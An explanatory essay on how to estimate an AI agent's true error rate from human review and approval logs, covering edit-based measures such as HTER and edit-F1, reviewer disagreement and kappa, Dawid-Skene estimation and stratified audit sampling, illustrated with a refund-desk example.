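Researchers in machine translation have worked on this problem for two decades. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defined translation edit rate as the amount of editing a person would need to do to make a machine's translation exactly match a reference translation. This measure penalises a good translation that differs from the reference, so the paper also proposed a human-targeted version, HTER, in which an editor repairs the machine's output and the repaired text serves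 as the reference.

The editor should make as few changes as possible while getting the meaning and grammar right. According to *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating translation quality, researchers then calculate

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the edited text.

Inserting "not" into the refund message gives an HTER of 1/9, or 0.11, because the final text has nine words. An editor who followed the instructions would not have replaced a correct message with "We've sent the money back", so the correct draft would score 0. HTER is therefore meant to measure the smallest repair, while the edits in an approval log include any change the reviewer chose to make.

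Snover and colleagues reported that the measure agreed with one person's judgement of a translation at least as well as a second person's judgement did. It became popular partly because the alternatives had drawbacks. *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2016) describes such measures as a compromise between human ratings, which people struggle to agree on, and fully automatic scores, which are less valid.

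Editors often change more than they need to. In *Post-editing quality*, a pilot study of five students who edited machine translations from English into Finnish, most of the edits were correct but 34% were unnecessary. The kinds of edit the study singled out included changes of word order and deletions of personal pronouns. Five students are too few to establish a general rate, but the finding shows that an edit can be correct without fixing anything.

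How much people edit also depends on how they understand the job. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with experts in language technology. The experts' HTER was more than ten points higher, on a scale where 100 means as many edits as there are words. The study suggests that translators know and follow the guidelines for this kind of work. The two groups did not edit exactly the same translations, so part of the gap may come from the texts. But a team that replaced one group of reviewers with the other could see HTER change this much without any change in the translation system.

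### Edits compared with ratings

If HTER measures quality, translations that need more editing should receive lower ratings. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun et al., 2020) tested this by collecting edits and ratings for the same machine translations. Professional translators rated each translated sentence from 0 to 100, and other people edited it without seeing the ratings.

Editing and ratings mostly agreed when averaged over a whole language pair. Translations from English into German had an average rating of 83 and an HTER of 0.18, while those from Nepali into English had a rating of 37 and an HTER of 0.66. The agreement was much weaker for single sentences. Across ten language pairs, the correlation between editing and rating ranged from −0.76 for Romanian to English to −0.14 for English to Japanese (−1 would be perfect agreement, since more editing should go with a lower rating). Editing therefore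 accounted for between 2% and 58% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation).

Two of their examples closely match the refund messages. In one, a man in a cage enjoys rubbing the rusted bars, and the machine translated "bars" into Chinese as "pub". Raters gave the translation 33, in the range for major mistakes, but the HTER was 0.33 because the repair was small. In the other, the machine translated an account of a fight literally but accurately. Raters gave it 73, in the range for translations that closely preserve the meaning, but the editor changed so much that the HTER was 1.00.

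A low correlation doesn't prove that the edits are the problem. Ratings are noisy too, although Fomicheva and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging up to six ratings per sentence and replacing scores that were far apart. When nearly all translations are good, as they were from English into German, there is also little variation for any measure to explain. Still, looking for the longest edits would have been a poor way to find the worst sentences in several of these languages.

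The choice of measure also affects which system looks best. Graham and colleagues evaluated programs that predict translation quality, once with HTER as the correct answer and once with human ratings. They found that the two rankings diverged, and they recommended ratings for future tests. Researchers have since increasingly collected other labels alongside edits. *MLQE-PE* added ratings, and *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* now lists three main kinds of label: HTER, direct ratings, and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which records the type and severity of each error. The survey notes that some researchers prefer ratings to HTER while others think the two capture different things. Both views are compatible with the "pub" example, where the sentence is quick to fix, as HTER shows, but badly wrong, as the rating shows.

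### Drafts for patients

AI-drafted replies to patients resemble an agent's drafts more closely than translations do. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that edit distance and message length are common measures of AI drafts in this field. In live trials, clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used before sending them.

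Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to estimate this editing on a large scale. Their data come from 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians. They trained models on about 144,000 of these and tested them on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. To estimate the edits, they compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and inferred the changes that would turn the draft into the reply. No clinician edited the drafts, although Dartmouth's news article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes physicians doing so. The hospital did not use the models for live messages.

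To compute a score called edit-F1, a program first split the clinician's reply into sentences. A language model then searched the AI draft for content matching each sentence. Sentences without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and unmatched content in the draft counted as text the clinician would have to delete. Edit-F1 combines the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers with the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The matching seems reliable, since the language model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

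The best commercial model scored 0.26, and the best of the smaller models that the researchers trained scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a reduction of about a quarter in the clinician's edits. They also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, which scored 0.24. The models' low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that their drafts were poor.

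By this measure, a colleague's reply would need as much editing as the best AI draft. The researchers attribute this to differences in judgement and preference between clinicians. Some clinicians, for example, thought telling patients what to do if things got worse was not worth the burden it placed on them. Counting the missing overlap as error would mean that three quarters of what experienced clinicians write to patients is wrong.

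The AI drafts may still have been worse than the clinicians' replies, because the score gives every sentence equal weight, so a missing pleasantry counts as much as a missing warning. Dartmouth's article describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Another physician might also have left out that question or worded it differently, and only someone who reads the replies can tell which differences matter.

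The two scores of about 0.25 also have different causes. The best AI draft covered 43% of the clinician's reply, while a colleague's reply covered 25%. However, clinicians could keep only 20% of the AI draft, compared with 26% of the colleague's reply. The AI drafts included more of what the clinician wanted to say, but also more that the clinician had left out. A reviewer could delete the extra text quickly, yet edit-F1 gives deletions the same weight as additions.

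Some heavy edits fix problems of substance. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a live trial where examples showed physicians keeping the drafts' pleasantries and changing the substance. A team that dismissed edits as stylistic would therefore miss real problems. In another live trial, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with minimal or no edits, so counting every edit as an error would probably make almost every draft look defective.

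### Drafts that nobody edits

An unedited draft can still contain an error, though researchers sometimes imply otherwise. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of translators in six languages, labels a chart of the sentences that translators left unedited as showing "error-less" output. That may be nearly true when professional translators compare every sentence with the original, but it is less safe to assume when a reviewer has a queue of drafts to get through.

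One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. A reviewer who writes a refund message from scratch has to look up the amount, while a reviewer who starts from a draft with "$60" in it may only ask whether $60 seems reasonable. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which six cancer specialists answered invented patient messages. Their replies were more alike when they worked from AI drafts. The drafts may have led them to the same wording and omissions, or reminded them all of the same correct advice. It matters which explanation is right because about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited.

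Reviewers may also notice a fault and leave it because fixing it isn't worth the time. For example, a reviewer may approve a message that says a refund takes "3–5 days" even though they know it usually takes six. This is an error under a written standard that requires correct times, but its edit distance is zero.

Reviewers sometimes leave text unedited because they run out of time. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, gave ten professional translators 90 minutes to edit 150 passages each. Three of them did not finish, and 233 of the 1,500 passages were excluded from the analysis. An approval log that recorded only the final text would show those 233 passages as unedited, as if they had needed no changes.

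People can also edit a text without the facts they need to correct it. In *On the correctness of machine translation*, participants repaired machine translations without seeing the original, and recovered the correct meaning in only about half of the sentences they edited. Missing content and mistranslated idioms seemed to be the hardest to fix. Similarly, a refund reviewer who sees a muddled draft but not the carrier's records may turn an obviously faulty message into a fluent but wrong one. Even people with the relevant knowledge can leave errors in a draft they edit, as the physicians described earlier did.

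### Drafts that reviewers abandon

Edit distance may be missing for the worst drafts, because reviewers ignore them and write their own replies. Hu and colleagues explain that clinicians can usually start from the AI draft or write a reply from scratch. In three live trials, clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts, though the share later rose to 36% in one trial.

A team can leave the other 80% or more out of the average or count them as edits, and both choices are misleading. Suppose the shop's agent writes 100 drafts, and reviewers use 20 of them, change 20% of the words in each, and write 80 fresh messages in place of the rest. If the team measures only the drafts that reviewers used, the average edit is 0.20, which looks good. If it compares all 100 drafts with the messages that went out, and the 80 fresh messages share almost no wording with the drafts, the average is close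 to (20 × 0.20 + 80 × 1.00) / 100 = 0.84, which looks terrible.

The figure of 0.20 leaves out drafts that were too poor to repair. The figure of 0.84 counts every abandoned draft as completely wrong, although some reviewers may never have opened the draft or may prefer to write their own messages. A message written from scratch may also have the same content as the draft. The log should therefore record "draft not used" as a separate outcome and, where possible, whether the reviewer opened the draft.

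Abandonment also limits how large a recorded edit can become. In Dartmouth's article, the family physician Tim Burdick, one of the researchers, says that editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. He guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of the text. The researchers have not yet measured editing time, so this is an experienced user's estimate. If reviewers do abandon drafts that need heavy editing, very bad drafts will mostly be missing from the edit data. A slightly better agent could then even raise the average edit size, because reviewers would start repairing drafts that they used to discard.

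### Separating corrections from rewording

The most direct remedy is to sort edits by what they change. Take the usual month of 1,000 refund drafts with 50 true errors, and suppose that reviewers now edit 300 drafts instead of rejecting any:

| What the reviewer did | True errors | Sound drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a fact, such as the amount | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Changed only the wording | 10 | 251 | 261 |
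| Sent the draft unchanged | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A team that counted every edit as an error would report 300 errors, six times the true number. If it counted only factual changes, it would report 39, much closer to the true number, but only 20 of those would be errors, as in the original example. Sorting the edits removes the noise from style edits, but the team still wouldn't know the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. It would also miss the 10 errors that survived a rewording and the 20 in drafts that nobody touched.

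Some edits may be neither factual corrections nor style changes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examined corrections that people gave to chatbots in conversation. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The recipe contained no mistake, and the complaint isn't about style. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the corrections would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. These were conversational complaints rather than edits, but a refund reviewer can also add a requirement that the agent had no way of knowing. Without a third category for such changes, the shop would count them as factual corrections.

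Sorting thousands of edits by hand takes a long time, so teams will want a language model to do it. But there is reason to check its work, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues also show that a model can overlook a correction when the uncorrected text reads well. They planted errors in answers to difficult questions and had other models revise the answers with or without a user's feedback. They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, and asked a strong model which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer 81% of the time when a small model had written the revisions, but only 55% of the time when a large model had. Classifying a single marked change should be easier, because the judge in this study had to compare two whole answers without being told where the error was.

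The choice of label also matters if a team uses past edits to decide which drafts to review carefully. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study how to spend a limited budget for expert review. Their label is 1 if the expert makes any change to the response and 0 if the expert confirms it. They prove that the best policy is to send a response for review when its probability of an edit exceeds a threshold, which is higher for responses that use more of the budget. These probabilities aren't known beforehand, so their program estimates them from earlier edits and adjusts the threshold as it goes.

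Mirrokni and colleagues tested the program on four sets of reasoning and factual questions, where they already had a label for every response. Nobody edited those answers for tone, and the researchers could count the edits the program had missed. A refund desk has neither advantage. Suppose reviewers edit 60% of the agent's apologies and 20% of its notices about large refunds, but only 2% of the apologies contain a true error, compared with 15% of the notices. If both take equally long to review, the policy will send the apologies for review first. Reviewing 100 apologies would expose at most 2 errors, while reviewing 100 notices could expose 15. The method would still work if the label for "any change" were replaced with one for "corrected a fact", but somebody would have to supply that label.

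### Weighting by severity

Sorting edits by type doesn't show how much harm an error would have done. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted one error in a database command that should delete only inactive accounts. They removed the last four words, which contain that restriction, so the command deletes every account. In another case, they changed "True" to "False", so that under the instructions everyone except administrators should proceed. The first error takes four edits to fix and the second takes one, but either could be far more serious than a paragraph of clumsy prose.

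Translation companies have long dealt with this by scoring errors instead of edits. As Fischer and Läubli explain, a qualified person marks each error with a type and a severity, and the score is the weighted sum of these errors. One industry standard has three severity levels (minor, major and critical), and another has two. MQM lets each company choose its own error types and weights. A translation passes if its score stays below a threshold.

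Suppose the shop gives minor errors a weight of 1, major errors 5 and critical errors 25. A message with three awkward phrases scores 3, and a message that wrongly tells the customer they have been paid scores 25. These scores correctly rank the second message as worse, which edit distance did not. But the weights are a policy decision, and a total may not show which kinds of errors produced it. Twenty-five awkward phrases also score 25, so the shop should count critical errors separately.

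Severity scores still cover only the errors that somebody noticed, and they take more work than logging edits automatically. A quicker version is to ask the reviewer after each edit what would have happened if the draft had gone out unchanged. METR obtained similar information when it asked maintainers how close a rejected patch was to being mergeable. Reviewers who have just rewritten a message may exaggerate how much it needed the work, so the team should have somebody else check a sample of the answers.

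### A baseline for each reviewer

A team can also measure how much a reviewer edits when nothing is wrong. It mixes drafts already known to be good with the agent's ordinary drafts and compares the reviewer's edits to each. The team doesn't need to sort individual edits to do this.

Fischer and Läubli ran nearly this experiment at an insurance company. They mixed professional human translations with machine translations and told the editors that everything came from the machine. The editors were supposed to correct spelling and grammar but leave the style alone.

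| Translation from German into | Edits per 100 words, human text | Edits per 100 words, machine text | Human as share of machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.22 | 4.71 | 47% |
| French | 7.42 | 7.99 | 93% |
| Italian | 3.67 | 3.81 | 96% |

In French and Italian, the editors changed the professionals' passages almost as much as the machine's. Most of the editing of the machine's text is therefore weak evidence that the machine did worse than a professional. However, editors flagged wrong terminology in 27 of the 237 human passages in French, so some of their changes to the professionals' work corrected real mistakes. Mixing the two sources also created inconsistencies, for instance when the human and the machine had chosen different French terms for the same kind of business. A proper baseline would use drafts that a second person had checked against the written standard.

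Suppose a refund reviewer changes 18% of the words in the agent's drafts in March and 15% of the words in known-good drafts. In April, after the shop installs a new version of the agent, those figures fall to 12% and 9%. The difference is 3 percentage points in both months, so the one-third drop in edits to the agent's drafts probably reflects a busier or more relaxed reviewer rather than a better agent.

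The difference of 3 points is not an error rate, because a reviewer who finds one wrong amount may rewrite the whole message or change a single digit. The known-good drafts should come from the agent, because a reviewer who dislikes its style will edit its sound drafts more than a colleague's. If the reviewer sends both a faulty draft and a known-good one unchanged, the difference is zero, so the shop still needs seeded errors to find out what the reviewer misses.

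## What does it mean when reviewers disagree about the same action?

Most approval logs hold one decision per proposal, so nobody can tell whether a second reviewer would have decided differently. Suppose the shop shows two reviewers the same draft, a $60 refund for a late parcel, and the first approves it and the second rejects it. The second reviewer may want firmer evidence that the parcel was late. She may know, unlike her colleague, that this customer has claimed for eleven late parcels this year. The policy may not define "late". Or one of them may have clicked the wrong button.

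Careless decisions are the easiest to correct, because the reviewer would change them if someone pointed them out. Even a few can distort the figures, though. In one test from *Human Interventions as Labels*, a person judged 60 agent runs and pressed the wrong key three times. The person's agreement with an automated overseer (Cohen's kappa) was 0.791 with those slips and 0.921 without them. An undo button might have prevented the slips, though more training wouldn't have.

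If reviewers disagree because they know different things, giving them more context will often resolve the disagreement. The shop could show the customer's earlier claims next to each draft. Training helps when the missing knowledge is general, such as what the refund policy says.

Differences in strictness are harder to correct. Two reviewers can know the same facts and the same policy and still need different amounts of evidence before they reject an action. Practising on shared examples would bring them closer together, but somebody has to decide how much evidence to require. If an unfair rejection harms the shop more than a wrong refund, the lenient reviewer may have the better threshold.

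When reviewers disagree because the standard is unclear, they need a clearer rule. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had to write one before people could judge whether a web-browsing agent had completed its tasks. For example, a user might ask for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent might book it through OpenTable. They decided to judge by the user's main intention, so a different booking site usually doesn't matter but an unrequested purchase does. Another team could reasonably choose a different rule. An expert on Rosset's team rechecked 30 runs that another project's annotators had labelled successes and changed 8 to failures, though some of those changes may reflect plain mistakes rather than a different standard.

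Some disagreement would remain no matter how much training, context and written guidance reviewers had. For example, they may never agree on whether an apology is warm enough. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers often treat such differences as noise because they assume every item has one true label, when several answers may be plausible. If the shop's written standard doesn't mention tone, a draft that half the reviewers find cold is not a true error.

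A team can partly separate these causes by showing reviewers some drafts they have already reviewed. A careless reviewer will often reverse her decision, while a strict one will usually repeat it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses similar data from four people who labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, then checked their own answers two months later. The researchers first assumed one right answer for everybody and counted any departure from the consensus as an error. Under that definition, errors depended more on the sentences than on the labeller. The odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs, but part of this difference arises because the researchers used the same labels to identify those pairs. When they instead allowed right answers to differ between people, and counted an answer as an error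 only if the labeller later rejected it, errors depended far more on the labeller than on the sentences.

### Why 95% agreement can be poor

Suppose two reviewers each see the same 1,000 proposals and reject 40, with 16 in common:

| | Second reviewer rejects | Second reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer rejects | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| First reviewer approves | 24 | 936 | 960 |
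| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 16 + 936 = 952 drafts, or 95.2%, but almost all of these are drafts that neither rejected. When one reviewer rejects a draft, the other rejects it only 40% of the time.

Two reviewers who rejected 4% of drafts at random would also agree most of the time. Both would reject 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the drafts and both would approve 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so they would agree on 92.32% by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

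kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.952 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.0288 / 0.0768 = 0.375.

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and these two reviewers achieved 37.5% of it. If each had rejected half of the drafts, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same raw agreement of 95.2% would give a kappa of 0.90.

A reviewer who approved everything without reading would agree with the first reviewer on 960 drafts, or 96%. That is higher than the attentive colleague's agreement rate, but the kappa would be 0.

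Kappa doesn't show which reviewer is right. If every rejection in the table was correct, the agent made at least 64 errors. If only the 16 shared rejections were correct, 24 of each reviewer's 40 rejections were wrong.

### Two committees for the same papers

The largest experiments in duplicate review come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. Both accepted 22 and both rejected 101. In 2021, when the committees didn't know their papers had been duplicated, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23.0%. Accepting papers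 at random at the same rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

The published counts give a kappa of 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021. The refund reviewers' kappa is only slightly higher, at 0.375, even though their raw agreement was 95%, compared with 77% for the 2021 committees. The 2021 figures include, as agreements, 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers, and kappa is 0.31.

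Reviewers in 2021 could also flag a paper for an ethics review, which they did about as rarely as refund reviewers reject a draft. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on 95.6% of the 882 papers, but their kappa was only 0.11.

Disagreement at this level seems common in the field. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that two committees would have reached different decisions on 20% to 25% of papers at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The estimate is exploratory and does not come from an experiment, and the method somewhat understated the disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 results.

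Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in the 2014 scores into a part that reviewers of the same paper shared (1.28), a part due to some reviewers scoring everything higher or lower (0.24), and a part specific to one reviewer's view of one paper (1.27). Correcting for strictness would remove only about 9% of the variation. The third part includes differences in expertise as well as taste, so the figures don't show how much better information could reduce it.

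Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the reviews why the two committees disagreed, and received answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the overseers called the paper a borderline case. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some committees disagreed because one had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

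Refund reviewers should agree more easily than these committees did, because whether a refund exceeds a $50 cap is less a matter of opinion than whether a paper is novel. But a log of harder decisions, such as whether code is good enough to merge, may contain just as much disagreement.

### People judging agents' work

Rosset and colleagues hired annotators to judge 106 runs of a web-browsing agent, with two people judging each run. The annotators first practised on ten runs with known answers. On 22 of the 106 runs, the pair disagreed about whether the agent had achieved the user's goal (kappa 0.57), and on 29 they disagreed about whether it had worked properly (kappa 0.45). An agent can work properly without achieving the goal, for example if it finds the right product but then meets a login page it can't pass.

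The annotators then saw an automated checker's verdicts and reasoning, and changed 16.6% of their own verdicts on the outcome, nearly all from success to failure. In one run, the agent had to find a weekly house cleaner. An annotator had been satisfied because the agent selected a "weekly" filter, but the cleaner it recommended came from a different source, which didn't confirm weekly visits.

About 35 verdicts changed. The 22 disputed runs contained only 22 verdicts of success, so roughly a dozen of the changes must have come from runs where both annotators had agreed that the agent succeeded. Some annotators may have deferred to the checker, but if its objections were sound, both annotators had missed errors in those runs.

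After these changes, the pairs disagreed about 18 runs instead of 22, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. The published figures imply that the share of success verdicts dropped from about 41% to 24%, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 52% to 64%. Kappas are hard to compare when the share of rejections differs.

Other studies found higher agreement. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students marked each item of a written checklist as pass or fail. Pairs agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs agreed on 88.4%. The tasks and agents differed, so the checklist may not explain the higher figures.

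People agree less about how an agent failed than about whether it did. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two annotators agreed on whether any failure had occurred in 87.6% of runs, but chose the same complete set of failure labels in only 63.2%. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators matched the final labels for where a risk came from 84.7% of the time. They matched the labels for how the agent had failed, where the categories are more similar, 67.3% of the time.

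### Estimating reviewers' error rates from their overlap

If several reviewers judge the same proposals, a team can try to estimate each reviewer's reliability without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It estimates the true labels and each reviewer's reliability together, as Chew and colleagues explain.

The method normally needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers' decisions can combine in four ways, which gives three independent numbers, too few to estimate the five unknowns (the error rate, plus each reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate). Three reviewers give seven numbers for seven unknowns. The method also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, so when an action really is an error, one reviewer missing it doesn't make another more likely to miss it.

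Suppose three reviewers judge the same 1,000 draft refunds. All three reject 9, exactly two reject 14, only one rejects 63, and none rejects the other 914. For simplicity, assume each reviewer makes an equal share of the rejections in each group.

1. Guess the true labels by majority vote. This makes 23 drafts errors.
2. Calculate each reviewer's rates as if these labels were correct. Each rejected about 18 of the 23 supposed errors and 21 of the other 977 drafts, so s is about 80% and f about 2.1%.
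3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each draft is an error. For a draft that two reviewers rejected, the error case has a weight of 0.023 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.0029, and the sound case has a weight of 0.977 × 0.021 × 0.021 × 0.979 = 0.0004. The probability of an error is 0.0029 / (0.0029 + 0.0004), or about 87%.
4. Go back to step 2, but count this draft as 0.87 of an error and 0.13 of a sound draft. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

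The estimates converge to about 29 errors, a catch rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. A draft that two reviewers rejected has a 92% chance of being an error, and one that a single reviewer rejected has a 10% chance. So the 63 lone rejections contain about 6 errors that a majority vote would have missed. When reviewers differ in skill, each gets separate catch and false-alarm rates, and a rejection by a reliable reviewer counts for more.

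The method fails if some errors are invisible to all the reviewers. Suppose the agent made 50 errors, but 20 of them, like the refunds for parcels that had arrived on time, were invisible on the review screen. The reviewers would treat those 20 drafts like sound ones and produce the same counts as above. The method would again report 29 errors and a catch rate of 68%, when the true catch rate is about 40%, because it treats unanimous approval as strong evidence that a draft is sound. The estimates would also fit the data perfectly, so neither a statistical check on these decisions nor a fourth reviewer with the same screen could reveal the problem.

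Reviewers do sometimes share blind spots. Shahidi and colleagues asked two rating teams at Meta to judge code changes, and each team failed to identify at least 22 of 25 hidden failures as incorrect. The same problem arises in a weaker form whenever some errors are harder than others for everyone to spot. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate the general point by imagining two committees that accept papers according to how many references they include, which would make their decisions consistent but wrong.

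### When one reviewer sees the error

Teams often settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each independently catch 40% of errors and reject 2% of sound drafts. With 50 errors in 1,000 refunds, three ways of combining their decisions give these results:

| Rule | Errors caught | Sound drafts rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 19 | 51% |
| Reject if at least two reject | 17.6 | 1.1 | 94% |
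| Reject if anybody rejects | 39.2 | 55.9 | 41% |

A majority vote among reviewers almost never rejects good work, but it catches fewer errors than a single reviewer would. Each reviewer misses more than half of the errors, so those who miss a given error usually outvote anyone who sees it.

A lone dissenter can also be more likely to be right than the majority. Suppose one reviewer rejects 80% of wrong drafts and 0.5% of sound ones, while her two colleagues each reject 40% of wrong drafts and 5% of sound ones. If 5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewers make their mistakes independently, a draft that only she rejects has a 77% chance of being wrong, while one that only her colleagues reject has a 40% chance.

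Two committees can each be unanimous and still reach opposite decisions, as happened with 24 papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless somebody had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. They rejected four papers for such flaws even though one committee had voted to accept them. A shop could adopt a similar rule. If one reviewer says that the parcel arrived on time, somebody should check the carrier's records instead of counting votes. If a reviewer dislikes the tone, the team can safely vote and record the split.

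When two reviewers disagree, many teams ask a third person to decide, as *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* did. In the example with two reviewers, the third would see the 48 disputed drafts but none of the 936 that both approved, so any errors both had missed in those 936 would stay hidden.

### When strict reviewers handle one agent's work

Disagreement also distorts comparisons between agents when each proposal has only one reviewer, as may have happened with the coding agents that Peralta and colleagues studied. Suppose the shop runs two agents that each make 50 errors in 1,000 refunds. A strict reviewer, who catches 60% of errors and rejects 6% of sound drafts, handles all of the first agent's work and rejects 30 + 57 = 87 drafts. A lenient reviewer, who catches 30% of errors and rejects 1% of sound drafts, handles the second agent's work and rejects about 25. The first agent looks more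 than three times worse, although both made the same number of errors. Even if the second agent made 100 errors, its reviewer would reject only 39 drafts.

The same thing happens with customer segments. If the strict reviewer handles all business customers, the agent will appear to have a problem with business customers, and the team may spend weeks trying to fix it.

Random assignment removes this bias. If each reviewer gets a random half of each agent's drafts, both agents will have about 56 rejections per 1,000. If the second agent instead makes 100 errors, it will have about 77 rejections, so ranking the agents by their logged rejections will give the correct order.

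Random assignment isn't always practical, for instance when only one reviewer has the authority to approve business refunds. The shop can then also send a random sample of her drafts to a colleague, with neither seeing the other's decision. On 200 shared drafts, the strict reviewer would reject about 17 and the lenient one about 5, a gap that chance would seldom produce. On 50 drafts, they would reject about 4 and 1, which would be weak evidence that one is stricter. Similar overlap let NeurIPS estimate its reviewers' strictness, since at least three people had scored each paper.

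When reviewers grade different runs, a difference in their pass rates could come from the reviewers or from the runs. In *iOSWorld* (2026), four annotators each graded a different set of 26 to 47 runs of a phone agent, and their pass rates ranged from 36% to 50%. The annotators with higher pass rates may have been more lenient, had easier tasks, or happened to get more successful runs. An automated judge's results for the same sets were consistent with theirs, which suggests that the runs differed more than the annotators did, provided that the judge was equally strict with every set.

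The shared drafts should cover every agent and every customer segment, because the same person may be strict with one kind of work and lenient with another. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that how closely software practitioners supervise agents depends on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. A reviewer's strictness with $20 refunds may therefore be a poor predictor of her strictness with $900 ones.

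## How can the true error rate be estimated from an approval log?

The most direct way to estimate an agent's error rate is to audit a sample of its proposals. A second reviewer judges each one carefully against a written standard, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The sample has to include approved proposals, because they contain the errors that reviewers missed.

In the original month at the refund desk, reviewers rejected 39 of 1,000 drafts and approved 961. Suppose an auditor judges all 39 rejections and finds that 20 were true errors. Judging 961 approvals would take too long, so the shop draws 200 of them at random, and the auditor finds 6 errors, or 3%. If 3% of the whole approved pile is wrong, the month had

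20 + 961 × 6/200 = 20 + 28.8 ≈ 49 errors,

which is close to the true 50. Statisticians call this a stratified sample, because it estimates each pile separately and then adds the results.

The auditor saw every rejection, so all the sampling uncertainty comes from the 761 approvals that nobody rechecked. The standard error for the approved pile is

961 × √(0.03 × 0.97/200 × (1 − 200/961)) ≈ 10.3 errors,

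where the last factor allows for the fifth of the pile that the auditor has already seen. A 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either way, from 29 to 69 errors in total. The formula is rough when an audit finds only six errors, and an exact calculation gives about 33 to 78. Auditing 400 approvals instead of 200 would cut the margin from about 20 errors to about 12. Judging the rejections again would not narrow it at all.

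The auditor can also estimate how well the reviewers did. They caught 20 of about 49 errors (41%) and rejected 19 of about 951 sound drafts (2%). If reviewers can edit drafts, the edited ones form a third pile, and the auditor should judge the agent's original draft rather than the version the reviewer sent.

### Choosing what to audit

The shop has to pick the 200 approvals at random. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, separate what an audit proves from what random sampling lets people infer. The refund audit proves that there were between 26 (20 + 6) and 787 errors, since all 761 unaudited approvals could be wrong. Only random selection justifies assuming that those 761 resemble the 200. If the auditor picks drafts that look suspicious, the 3% error rate will probably be too high for the rest.

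Dividing the approvals further, for example by amount, can make the estimate more precise. Choi and colleagues grouped a language model's answers by its stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when they sampled an equal number from each group, and 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. The method worked even though many models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, because confidence only determined the grouping.

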